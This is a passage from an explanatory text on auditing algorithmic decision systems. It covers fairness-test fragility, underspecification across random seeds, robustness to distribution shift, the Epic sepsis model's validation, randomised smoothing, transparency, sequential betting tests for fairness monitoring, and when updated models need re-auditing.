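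In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of fragility by generating pairs of slightly different datasets and searching for pairs on which a recommended practice gave different results. In one version of a census dataset, gender influenced people's occupations, and removing two variables from the model widened the gap between men and women by 0.15. In another version, which fitted the original data equally well, the influence ran the other way, and every removal they tried narrowed the gap. Two well-known post-processing methods, including cutoff adjustment, were not robust in most cases. Because the researchers searched for failures, their results show that these methods can fail after a small change, but not how often they would in practice.

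### What auditors need besides the score

An impact ratio or an error rate can't tell an auditor whether the label was suitable, which records the developer dropped or how many tests the developer ran before choosing one to report. Auditors therefore need a record of these choices as well as the score. For a hiring tool, that would include:

- the outcome that the model predicts, such as "recruiters invited this person" or "this person stayed for a year", and the alternatives that the provider considered
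- the applicants and variables that the provider left out, and how accuracy and fairness changed as a result
- the cutoffs and other rules that turn scores into decisions, and who set them
- every fairness test that the provider ran, including those with worse results

An auditor can test a fixed model in several ways using only its predictions, the true outcomes and the groups people belong to, so the supermarket's audit firm could do this without the provider's weights. The firm should choose its main test before seeing any results, then report how much the score changes under other reasonable tests. Rebuilding the model with different choices requires more access and computing power, but it may not require 61,440 models. Simson and colleagues could identify the most important decisions almost as well from a random 1% of the combinations as from all of them.

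A record is useful only if somebody questions it. Allegheny County's developers wrote in a footnote to a 2017 report that one threshold for choosing variables was "rather arbitrary" and found by "trial and error". That threshold could have determined whether a history of mental health treatment counted against a family. The footnote was public for years before the ACLU's audit drew attention to it.

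Some design choices also look harmless in documentation. The healthcare software's developer followed standard industry practice by predicting cost, so an auditor who read "label: total cost" in a design record might have seen nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they could compare the scores with patients' diagnoses and laboratory results, which the hospital held and the developer had not used as its label.

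## Do robustness and transparency come from design choices too?

Developers hardly notice making some of the choices that affect robustness. Training a model usually involves random numbers, for instance to set its starting weights and the order of the training data. A *random seed* is the number that determines all of these, and developers typically pick it arbitrarily.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one over another. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the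 ordinary photographs gave little indication of how it would do on the pixelated ones.

The researchers call this problem *underspecification*, which means that the same development process can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. They found it in medical models too. The performance of ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten versions of a skin-condition model differed in how evenly they performed across skin types, although some differences could be noise.

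The problem persists in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different random seeds. The six versions' error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data, but by 8.57 points on a different collection, where the version that had done best on the familiar recordings did worst.

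The seed also affected fairness. Across nine versions, it accounted for 85% of the variation in one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, while how much the model compressed the audio accounted for 8%. For gender and age, compression mattered more. Training on about twice as much speech, with more varied recordings, reduced the seed's influence but didn't remove it.

An audit of one trained model may therefore not apply to the next, even if the provider trains both with the same code and data. A provider can reduce this risk by training several versions and testing each under the conditions it is likely to meet, but somebody has to choose which conditions to test.

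### Does varied training data make models robust?

Researchers have developed many special training methods for robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image models under 213 conditions to find out whether such methods help with changes that arise naturally, such as photographs from a new source. Because more accurate models tend to do better on new photographs anyway, the study measured *effective robustness*:

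ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the new photographs expected of an ordinary model with the same standard score. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on the new photographs, a model that scores 80% and 72% has an effective robustness of 4 points.

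Most of the special methods gave no effective robustness to natural changes. Models trained to resist deliberate tampering coped better with small differences between neighbouring video frames, but they were often less accurate overall. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several kinds of natural change, and it didn't always work.

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. Earlier models typically lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on one set of new photographs, but CLIP lost about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons for the smaller loss. They found that changing the training images affected effective robustness, but replacing ordinary labels with captions for the same images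 did not. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause.

Later work showed that some of this robustness was familiarity. Many researchers had tested CLIP on drawings and paintings, assuming that these were new to it, but its training data contained many such pictures. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained versions of CLIP on sets of about 57 million images with different contents:

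| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings, paintings and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by drawings and similar | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random images from the web | 37.6% | 40.7% |

The version trained only on photographs recognised about half as many drawings as the others. Varied data had helped largely because it included drawings like those in the test. So an auditor who doesn't know what is in the training data can't tell whether a robustness test contains anything new to the model.

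Recent models can nevertheless cope with some unfamiliar images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) introduces six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles that each contain a different picture. The best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human participants.

The evidence on other kinds of model is mixed. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve existing models that analyse images of tissue samples. Larger models were more robust only up to a medium size, and the researchers credit varied training data and model architecture instead. But the models differed in several ways at once, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the data. For models that analyse tables of data, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that those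 trained on real data scored highest under changed conditions, but lost at least as much accuracy as those trained on artificial data.

Ordinary test scores remain a poor guide to robustness. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test of models that control robots, one model succeeded at 97.8% of tasks under normal conditions and another at 93.3%. When conditions changed while the robot was working, the first fell to 70.1% and the second to 73.8%.

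### How the choice of test changed the results for a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the health-records company Epic released a model that regularly calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level tested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

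One possible reason for the difference was that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Another was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so the doctor may learn nothing new from an alert that follows the order.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, investigated this using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that staff had recognised possible sepsis. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time counting a different set of its predictions:

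| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was the same in every row, but its AUC ranged from impressive to slightly worse than guessing. The last row is the most relevant to a hospital that wants early warnings, because in 85% of sepsis cases the signs of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. That row may be a little unfair to the model, though, since it has less data early in a stay. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's data encode doctors' suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic replied that hospitals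 with different workflows had published evidence that patients benefited, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

By then Epic had released a second version, in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a different type of model and a widely accepted clinical definition of sepsis, and is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Counting only predictions made before staff showed signs of recognising sepsis lowered the new model's AUC slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

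This is a real improvement, but Epic changed several things at once, so these results don't show which change helped most. False alarms also remain common. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of patients who triggered an alert didn't develop sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy the threshold used elsewhere.

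Even this test depended on a choice about which patients to count. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood-count result yet. The test therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. They made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site, and the published AUC doesn't measure how well the model would work for them.

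In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version of the Epic sepsis model, while more than 100 still used the original. An auditor who reads that a hospital uses the model therefore has to ask which version it is and whether anyone has tested that version there.

### A single technique with a proof

The best counterexample to the general argument is *randomised smoothing*, which protects a classifier against small deliberate changes to its input. An attacker can sometimes make a model misread a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. To prevent this, the smoothed system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them with the original model and returns the most common answer.

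Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this system can withstand. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half. Then no change smaller than R can alter the answer:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.25 and the model labels 97.7% of noisy copies "cat", then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.5. Each colour value in the picture runs from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all these values.

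The proof covers every change below that size, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It works with any classifier, whatever its training data. It also applies to each picture separately, so it stays valid for that picture if the mix of pictures changes, as long as the model and the noise stay the same. Few other audit findings stay valid through such a change. In practice, the system has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. The researchers set this chance at 0.1%.

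However, the guarantee is narrow. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, so a guarantee of 0.5 doesn't cover it. It also doesn't cover most ordinary changes, such as a rotated picture or a new camera. And it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the model mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue, smoothing can make that mistake very stable.

Design choices still determine how useful the technique is. Adding more noise can protect against larger changes but makes pictures harder to recognise. The original model also usually has to learn from noisy pictures first. On a standard set of photographs, the researchers' system gave a correct answer that was guaranteed to withstand changes of up to 0.5 for only 49% of pictures.

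### Four kinds of transparency

People use "transparency" for several different things. In the supermarket's case, they could include:

- an *explanation of a decision*, such as the reasons why one applicant scored 62
- an *interpretable model*, whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a short list of questions with points for each answer
- *documentation* of the data, tests and design choices behind the tool
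- *disclosure of use*, which means telling applicants that software scores them

A system can have one of these properties without the others. Anyone with the scoring sheet could follow Kentucky's risk tool, for example, but couldn't tell from the sheet how differently judges would respond to the tool's recommendations.

Techniques for explaining individual decisions often disagree, partly because they answer different questions. Suppose a tool invites applicants to interview if they have shop experience or a retail qualification, and Maria has both. One common approach removes each fact in turn to see whether the decision changes. Maria would still get an interview if she lacked only one of them, so this method gives both facts an importance of zero. Another approach starts with neither fact, adds them in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Whichever comes first secures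 the interview, so each gets half the credit. Both calculations are correct, but they would give Maria very different explanations of the decision.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on real datasets and found that they often disagreed, for example about which features mattered most. Data scientists tended to resolve such conflicts with rules of thumb, such as relying on the method they preferred. An organisation could also pick whichever explanation looks best. An auditor should therefore find out who chose the method and whether other methods give a similar answer.

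An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can inspect its calculation, but it may not help them notice mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model's predictions to estimate the prices of New York flats. Some participants could see how the model calculated each price, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction.

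People who saw a simple model's calculation were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow that output more closely when doing so would have helped them, and they were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual flats, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them. The participants weren't property experts, so professionals might do better. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a clear model makes human oversight effective. The auditor can check whether people catch errors by planting mistakes, as in the recruiter test.

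### Transparency that organisations can withdraw

Documentation and disclosure depend mostly on what an organisation decides to publish. Several Dutch cities keep public *algorithm registers*, which list the software the cities use to make or support decisions. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one city's entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules instead of learning from data, so its reasoning should in principle be unusually easy to follow.

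According to the register, the city had assessed the tool's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but the register didn't include the findings. Staff from civil society organisations couldn't tell who had taken part, when the assessments had happened, or whether they covered the current version. The city let the researchers read the rights assessment, which contained no error rate because errors were supposedly "so marginal that no number can be attached". Without a count, the city had no good way to check this.

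The study covered one tool and had only eight participants, four of whom worked for the city, so other registers may be better. The city also deserves some credit for cooperating with researchers who were likely to criticise it. But the case shows that even simple technology can be opaque to the people it affects. Avola's rules did not prevent the city from publishing the assessments or counting the errors.

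Organisations can also become less open. Since 2023, researchers have scored the developers of *foundation models*, large models that other companies build products on, against 100 indicators of transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people used their models.

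Part of the fall reflects new indicators and the addition of new companies, so it doesn't measure how much any one developer changed. The index also measures what companies disclose, not whether their models are good. But the gap between 95 and 14 is too large for technology alone to explain, since all of these companies could publish more about models they had already built. An auditor may therefore find that evidence available for one version of a model is not available for the next.

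### When one property comes at the expense of another

Owotogbe and colleagues note that measures to improve robustness can reduce fairness or make a system harder to explain. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured one such conflict in *To be Robust or to be Fair*. They examined *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on pictures altered to mislead it. The method makes models harder to fool on average, but the benefit was very uneven:

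| Type of picture | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on pictures altered to mislead the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 93% | 67% |
| Cats | 65% | 17% |

The training data contained equal numbers of each type of picture, and models trained in the ordinary way didn't show such severe differences. These are types of object, not groups of people, so the result isn't direct evidence of discrimination. But a company that used adversarial training for face recognition would need to test robustness separately for each group, and might have to accept lower average robustness to protect the group the system serves worst.

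The general argument is therefore strongest for fairness, because calibration and equal error rates conflict, so no technique can satisfy every reasonable standard. For robustness, the argument holds for the changes that most deployed systems face, such as new patients, cameras or customers. It fails for small, precisely defined changes, where randomised smoothing provides a guarantee regardless of the training data.

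The conclusion is right for transparency, but the cause given for it is wrong. Choices about data, models and validation determine what there is to explain, while managers and lawmakers largely decide who gets to see it. To make its hiring tool more transparent, a provider could start by publishing the test results it already has.

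## Can testing keep up with a changing system?

A published test result describes one version of a tool and one set of people, so the obvious remedy is to keep testing. Vadlamani and colleagues think auditors should treat repeated testing as a way to monitor risk. An auditor would repeatedly estimate the probability that a system is breaking a stated limit, such as a minimum impact ratio, and step in when that probability became too high. Their paper sets out an agenda more than a method. Suitable methods exist, but they don't include the significance test, the most familiar statistical tool.

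### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose a hiring tool treats men and women equally, and an auditor runs a significance test every month at the 5% level. Each test then has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the auditor uses only new applicants' data each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

Pooling all the data so far makes the risk of a false positive grow more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. The risk still reaches about 14% after five equally spaced tests and 19% after ten. An auditor who keeps testing until a result is significant, which statisticians call *peeking*, will eventually get a significant result even if the tool is fair.

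The auditor could make each test stricter than the one before, for example by allowing a 2.5% risk of a false alarm in the first month, 1.25% in the second and so on. The total risk then never exceeds 5%. But by the twelfth month the allowed risk is about 0.001%, so the auditor would probably miss a moderate problem that began in the autumn.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that an auditor can check as often as they like. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the tool favours men. Applicants arrive in pairs, one man and one woman. X is 1 if the tool selects the man and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is the same for the woman. After each pair, the auditor multiplies the money by

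1 + λ(X − Y)

where λ is the stake. With a stake of 0.2, the money grows by 20% if the tool selects only the man and shrinks by 20% if it selects only the woman. It stays the same if the tool selects both or neither.

If the tool selects men and women at the same rate, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the auditor shouldn't expect to make money. The auditor raises the alarm if the money reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the threshold is £20.

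The limit holds however often the auditor looks. Suppose the tool is fair, and let q be the chance that the money ever reaches £20. An auditor who stops at that point has at least £20 with probability q and can't have less than £0 otherwise, so the average final amount is at least £20q. But no stopping rule can raise the average in a fair game above the £1 the auditor started with. Therefore 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%. This is called Ville's inequality.

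Now suppose the tool selects 60% of men and 40% of women. It selects only the man in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, and only the woman in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. In 100 typical pairs the auditor wins 36 times and loses 16 times, which turns £1 into 1.2³⁶ × 0.8¹⁶, or almost £20. So the alarm takes about 100 pairs, although an unlucky run could easily take 150.

The auditor can change the stake before each pair, as long as the choice depends only on earlier pairs. A negative stake is a bet that the tool favours women. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that adjusts the stake between −0.5 and 0.5 as evidence accumulates.

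The researchers compared their betting test with ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false alarms. Correcting it with the halving scheme usually made it slower than the betting test at detecting real unfairness. When the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one partway through, even the corrected test sometimes exceeded its false-alarm limit, while the betting test stayed within its limit. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies the same approach to changes in how a language model behaves.

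### How long an alarm takes

A gap of 20 percentage points is unusually easy to detect. The supermarket's tool had a gap of 5 points, selecting 30% of men and 25% of women. Even with the best possible stake, about 0.125, the auditor would typically need around 960 pairs to raise the alarm. That would take about seven months, because the supermarket gets about 133 applications from women a month. Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected wait grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the wait.

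That test would also apply the wrong criterion. The tool's impact ratio of 0.83 met the 0.8 benchmark, but a test for any gap will eventually raise an alarm over even a trivial one. Chugg and colleagues offer a version that ignores gaps below a chosen size. An auditor could adapt the bet to the benchmark by replacing X − Y with 0.8X − Y and using only positive stakes. If women's selection rate is at least 0.8 times men's, the bet doesn't make money on average, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

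This version would have caught the employer whose impact ratio fell to 0.65 when school-leavers applied, but only after about 700 pairs, given selection rates of 34% and 22%.

A fixed stake also loses money while the tool is fair, because one win and one loss leave the auditor with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original amount. If the tool selected half of each group for 1,000 pairs before the 60% to 40% gap opened, the alarm would take about 440 pairs after the gap opened, instead of 100. The automatic rule reduces this problem by keeping stakes small while there is little evidence of a gap.

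Chugg and colleagues' test can continue through model updates, but an alarm then shows only that some version was unfair, not necessarily the current one. An auditor who wants a separate answer for each version has to restart the test at £1 after every update, and each new test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. With twelve updates a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is back to 46%.

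To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the auditor could raise the alarm level to £240 for each version. Detecting the gap of 60% to 40% would then take about 180 pairs. At 133 pairs a month, the test would often still be running when the provider replaced the version.

### Testing many groups at once

Auditors usually need to make more than one comparison. Suppose a chain monitors 20 regions, each with its own bet. If every region had an alarm level of £20, the risk of a false alarm in at least one of them could be far above 5%. The standard solution, a Bonferroni correction, multiplies the alarm level by the number of bets, which makes it £400. Because money grows by multiplication, this only doubles the wait in the affected region, from about 100 pairs to 200.

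Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, point out that this correction wastes evidence when many groups have a problem, because it looks only at the most successful bet. They study two alternatives:

- The auditor can *average* the 20 amounts and raise the alarm at £20. This is never slower than the correction, because one region with £400 is enough to bring the average to £20.
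- The auditor can *multiply* the amounts together. If all 20 regions have the gap of 60% to 40%, the alarm takes about five pairs per region. But if only one region has it, fixed stakes in the 19 fair regions lose more than the unfair region gains, and the alarm may never sound. Multiplying also requires the regions' results to be independent of one another.

Bharti and colleagues combine the two in a test that works well whether few or many groups are affected. The test shows only whether there is a problem somewhere, so the auditor still has to find which region caused the alarm.

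### Did the update make the system fairer?

A provider may want to claim that an update has reduced a disparity. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examines how reliably an audit can support that claim. The auditor runs the updated model and a frozen copy of the original on the same new cases, calculates the gap between two groups for each model, and subtracts the original's gap from the updated one's. A negative result means updating reduced the gap. The auditor then averages the results over several reporting periods.

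This can give the wrong answer even with perfect data collection, because auditors usually measure the size of a gap and ignore its direction. A model with no gap may seem to favour men by two points in one sample and women by two points in the next. The average of +2 and −2 is zero, but the average *size* is two. Random variation therefore makes small gaps look larger than they are, but hardly affects large ones.

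In Ceross and Zhu's example, the original model has a true-positive rate of 50% in both groups. The update raises it to 55% in one group, so the true change in the gap is +5 points. On average, an auditor would find the following:

| Cases in each group, per period | Original model's gap (truly 0) | Updated model's gap (truly 5) | Estimated change (truly +5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 8.93 | 9.79 | +0.86 |
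| 100 and 400 | 4.46 | 6.13 | +1.67 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 1.99 | 5.04 | +3.05 |

The sample makes the original model look unfair, so the update seems to have done less damage than it did. Averaging over ten periods doesn't remove this bias, because every period has the same bias. It does reduce the random variation by about two-thirds, so the estimates cluster more tightly around +3.05 and the auditor becomes more confident in a wrong number. Sampling more cases in each period reduces the bias. Keeping the plus and minus signs when averaging the gaps would avoid it, but then a period that favoured men could cancel out one that favoured women.

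An auditor also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion. Ceross and Zhu set a margin of half a point. Under their rule, an auditor declares a reduction in the gap only if the whole 95% interval lies below −0.5, and an increase only if it all lies above +0.5. They compared two standard ways of calculating the interval from the same data. The *percentile* method takes the middle 95% of results from thousands of simulated resamples. The *basic* method flips that interval around the estimate. If the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −3.3 to +0.1, the basic interval runs from −4.1 to −0.7. The two intervals are equally wide, but only the basic one lies entirely below −0.5 and so supports a claim that the gap shrank.

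In 2,000 simulated audits of true-positive rates, this choice made a large difference:

| | Percentile method | Basic method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic method produced almost five times as many correct conclusions as the percentile method, but 43 of its 419 conclusions were wrong, or about 10%, compared with about 4% for the percentile method. Thirteen of the 43 were findings of a reduction that hadn't happened. A client who wants a clear answer may prefer the basic method, and a reader who sees only the final report can't tell how that choice affected the risk of error. These figures come from one selected setting with simple models, and neither method was better everywhere. Most audits were inconclusive with either method, even with 1,250 cases in each of ten periods.

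Even when a test correctly finds that the gap between groups has shrunk, the system may have become worse for the people it affects. A tool that selects 60% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women could close the gap by rejecting more men. In an example with US census data, Ceross and Zhu found that updating the models reduced the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points, while the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represented, the gap grew by 0.53 points instead, although the models' predictions were the same. They recommend reporting each group's rates as well as the gap, and setting the margin before looking at the results.

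The comparison also requires a working copy of the original model, which a customer that uses a hosted model may not have.

### Can one audit cover future versions?

Testing every update takes time, so an auditor might prefer to approve some future versions in advance. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies when this is possible. The provider tells the auditor which models it might switch to, and the auditor looks for those that would preserve the audited property. The paper focuses on the gap in selection rates between groups.

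Suppose the current tool has a gap of 5 points and the provider is considering four replacements, with gaps of 4.8, 5.3, 9 and 1. If the auditor tolerates a difference of half a point, the first two preserve the result. The fourth doesn't, although it is the fairest, because "preserve" here means keeping the gap about the same. The definition also ignores direction, so a model that favoured women by 5 points would count as preserving a 5-point gap in favour of men. An auditor who wanted to protect applicants would set a maximum gap instead.

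Ajarra and Basu define two levels of auditability for a set of possible models. The set is *weakly auditable* if an auditor with a limited sample can, with high probability, find one model in it that matches the audited gap as closely as the set allows, within a chosen tolerance. It is *strongly auditable* if the auditor can find all the models that preserve the gap, and only those.

Any finite set is auditable in both senses. For the weak version, the sufficient number of sample decisions grows with

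(18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ)

where N is the number of possible models, ε the tolerance and δ the acceptable chance of failure. Taken at face value, with ε and δ both at 0.05, this gives about 53,000 decisions for ten models and 136,000 for a million. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real audit may need far fewer. With only ten candidates, the auditor could simply run each one on the same stored applications.

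For infinite sets, auditability depends on how many different patterns of treatment the models can produce. Suppose there are two men and one woman. A flexible model could select among them in eight ways, but these produce only five different gaps between men's and women's selection rates. For instance, selecting everyone and selecting no one both give a gap of zero. Ajarra and Basu's *SP dimension* counts patterns in roughly this way, and a set is weakly auditable only if its SP dimension is finite. Since there are fewer gaps than ways of selecting people, measuring the gap can require less information than reconstructing the model.

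They also prove that a set with no limit on its flexibility is not auditable in either sense. They note that real models have a finite number of parameters, so this result doesn't strictly apply to them. But the required sample grows with the SP dimension, so approving updates in advance could still be impractical for a large neural network. Even when the set has no limit, an auditor can measure the current version's gap from a sample of its decisions. But the auditor can't vouch for future versions if the provider reserves the right to switch to any model.

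Strong auditing is too difficult for most infinite sets of models, so Ajarra and Basu suggest drawing models at random and estimating the share that preserve the gap. If only 5 of 100 do, an auditor should expect most updates to invalidate the result. They tried this on COMPAS records and on data about school pupils, replacing a simple model with a small neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 sample decisions, the error in the estimated gap was about 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the pupils, both larger than their half-point tolerance.

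The theory also covers changes to the model only, not changes in who applies.

### What monitoring needs besides a good test

These methods depend on somebody having the data, knowing what to measure and responding to the result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) investigated why this is difficult in practice. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 outside experts and staff from over ten federal agencies. It focuses on generative AI and collects the obstacles that practitioners described, but doesn't measure how common each one is.

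Missing outcomes are among the most serious problems. An auditor can calculate selection rates from the tool's decisions on the same day, but true-positive rates also require someone to establish who was qualified. A betting test would need about 300 pairs of qualified applicants to detect the gap between the supermarket's rates of 60% and 50%. The chain receives about 53 applications from qualified women a month, so collecting the data would take almost six months, and recruiters would have to assess every applicant. If "qualified" meant doing well in the job for six months, the test would raise an alarm after about a year and would cover only the people the chain had hired.

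Testing takes even longer for small groups. If a group submits five applications a month, collecting the 100 pairs needed to detect even a 20-point gap takes 20 months. A test may therefore raise no alarm simply because there is too little data, and Ceross and Zhu warn against presenting an inconclusive audit as evidence that there is no problem.

Many organisations also haven't decided what would count as a problem. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and wanted thresholds for how far a system could depart from it before somebody had to respond. Vadlamani and colleagues note that fairness has some definitions in regulations, while much safety research relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it. Monitoring requires events that can be counted, such as replies that reveal one customer's address to another.

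Even when auditors have a clear criterion, the records they need may be incomplete. Large systems often keep logs in several places, and employees may use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Logs can also contain personal data that a company may not lawfully share with an auditor. Some participants said that customers had little reason to pay for monitoring, and others said that approval for a field study could take months.

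Rao and colleagues found no agreement on how often to monitor. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A betting test removes the statistical penalty for checking often, but each check may still require staff time, computing power or new labels.

Participants also said that it was often unclear what to do when a monitor found something unusual. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The supermarket can change its cutoff, but only the provider can change the model, and the audit firm can do neither. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that organisations have to correct a deployed system quickly, which usually leaves no time to retrain it fully. Before monitoring starts, the supermarket and the provider could agree in their contract what each will do after an alarm. For example, recruiters might read every application the tool rejects until the provider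 has found the cause.

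## When does a changed system need a new audit?

The contract between the supermarket and its provider could also state when the audit firm has to come back. The firm only needs to know whether its conclusion still holds, so it can leave aside whether the updated tool is still the same tool, as philosophers ask about a ship whose planks sailors replace one by one. If a provider rewrote all of a tool's code without altering any decisions, the old conclusion would still apply. But the impact ratio of the employer that attracted school-leavers fell to 0.65 even though nothing in its model had changed.

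### Twelve small updates

Suppose an auditor finds an impact ratio of 0.90 on 1 January, and the provider then updates the tool on the last day of every month, lowering the ratio by 0.015 each time. If the tool selects 30% of men throughout, about two fewer women in every 400 get an interview after each update, a change few people would notice. The ratio falls below 0.8 with the July update and reaches 0.72 by the end of the year.

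A rule for re-auditing can rely on fixed intervals, on listed events or on ongoing monitoring. These rules would have very different results here:

| Rule | When someone finds a ratio below 0.8 | Audits or checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every year | 1 January | 1 |
| Audit every six months | 1 January | 2 |
| Audit after any update that moves the ratio by more than 0.02 | Never | 0 |
| Audit once the ratio has moved by more than 0.05 since the last audit | 31 August | 2 |
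| Run every new version on the same stored applications | 31 July | 7 |

New York's hiring law and the Digital Services Act both use yearly audits. A fixed date is simple and prevents disputes about whether an audit is due. But at the supermarket, about 670 women would apply between the July update and the January audit. Auditing every six months wouldn't help, because on 1 July the ratio would still be 0.81.

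The 0.02 rule fails because it compares each version with the one before. A better rule compares each version with the last one an auditor examined. For example, in its 2017 guidance on software changes to medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers compare a new version with the one the agency most recently cleared, and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then.

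Running each version on stored applications is quick, but it can't detect a change in who applies. To detect that, the supermarket would have to monitor its live decisions. A betting test would need roughly 3,200 pairs of applicants to establish that a ratio of 0.72 is below 0.8, and the supermarket would need two years to collect them. A provider that pooled the records of 20 similar customers could finish the test in about five weeks, if the tool treated applicants the same way at each customer.

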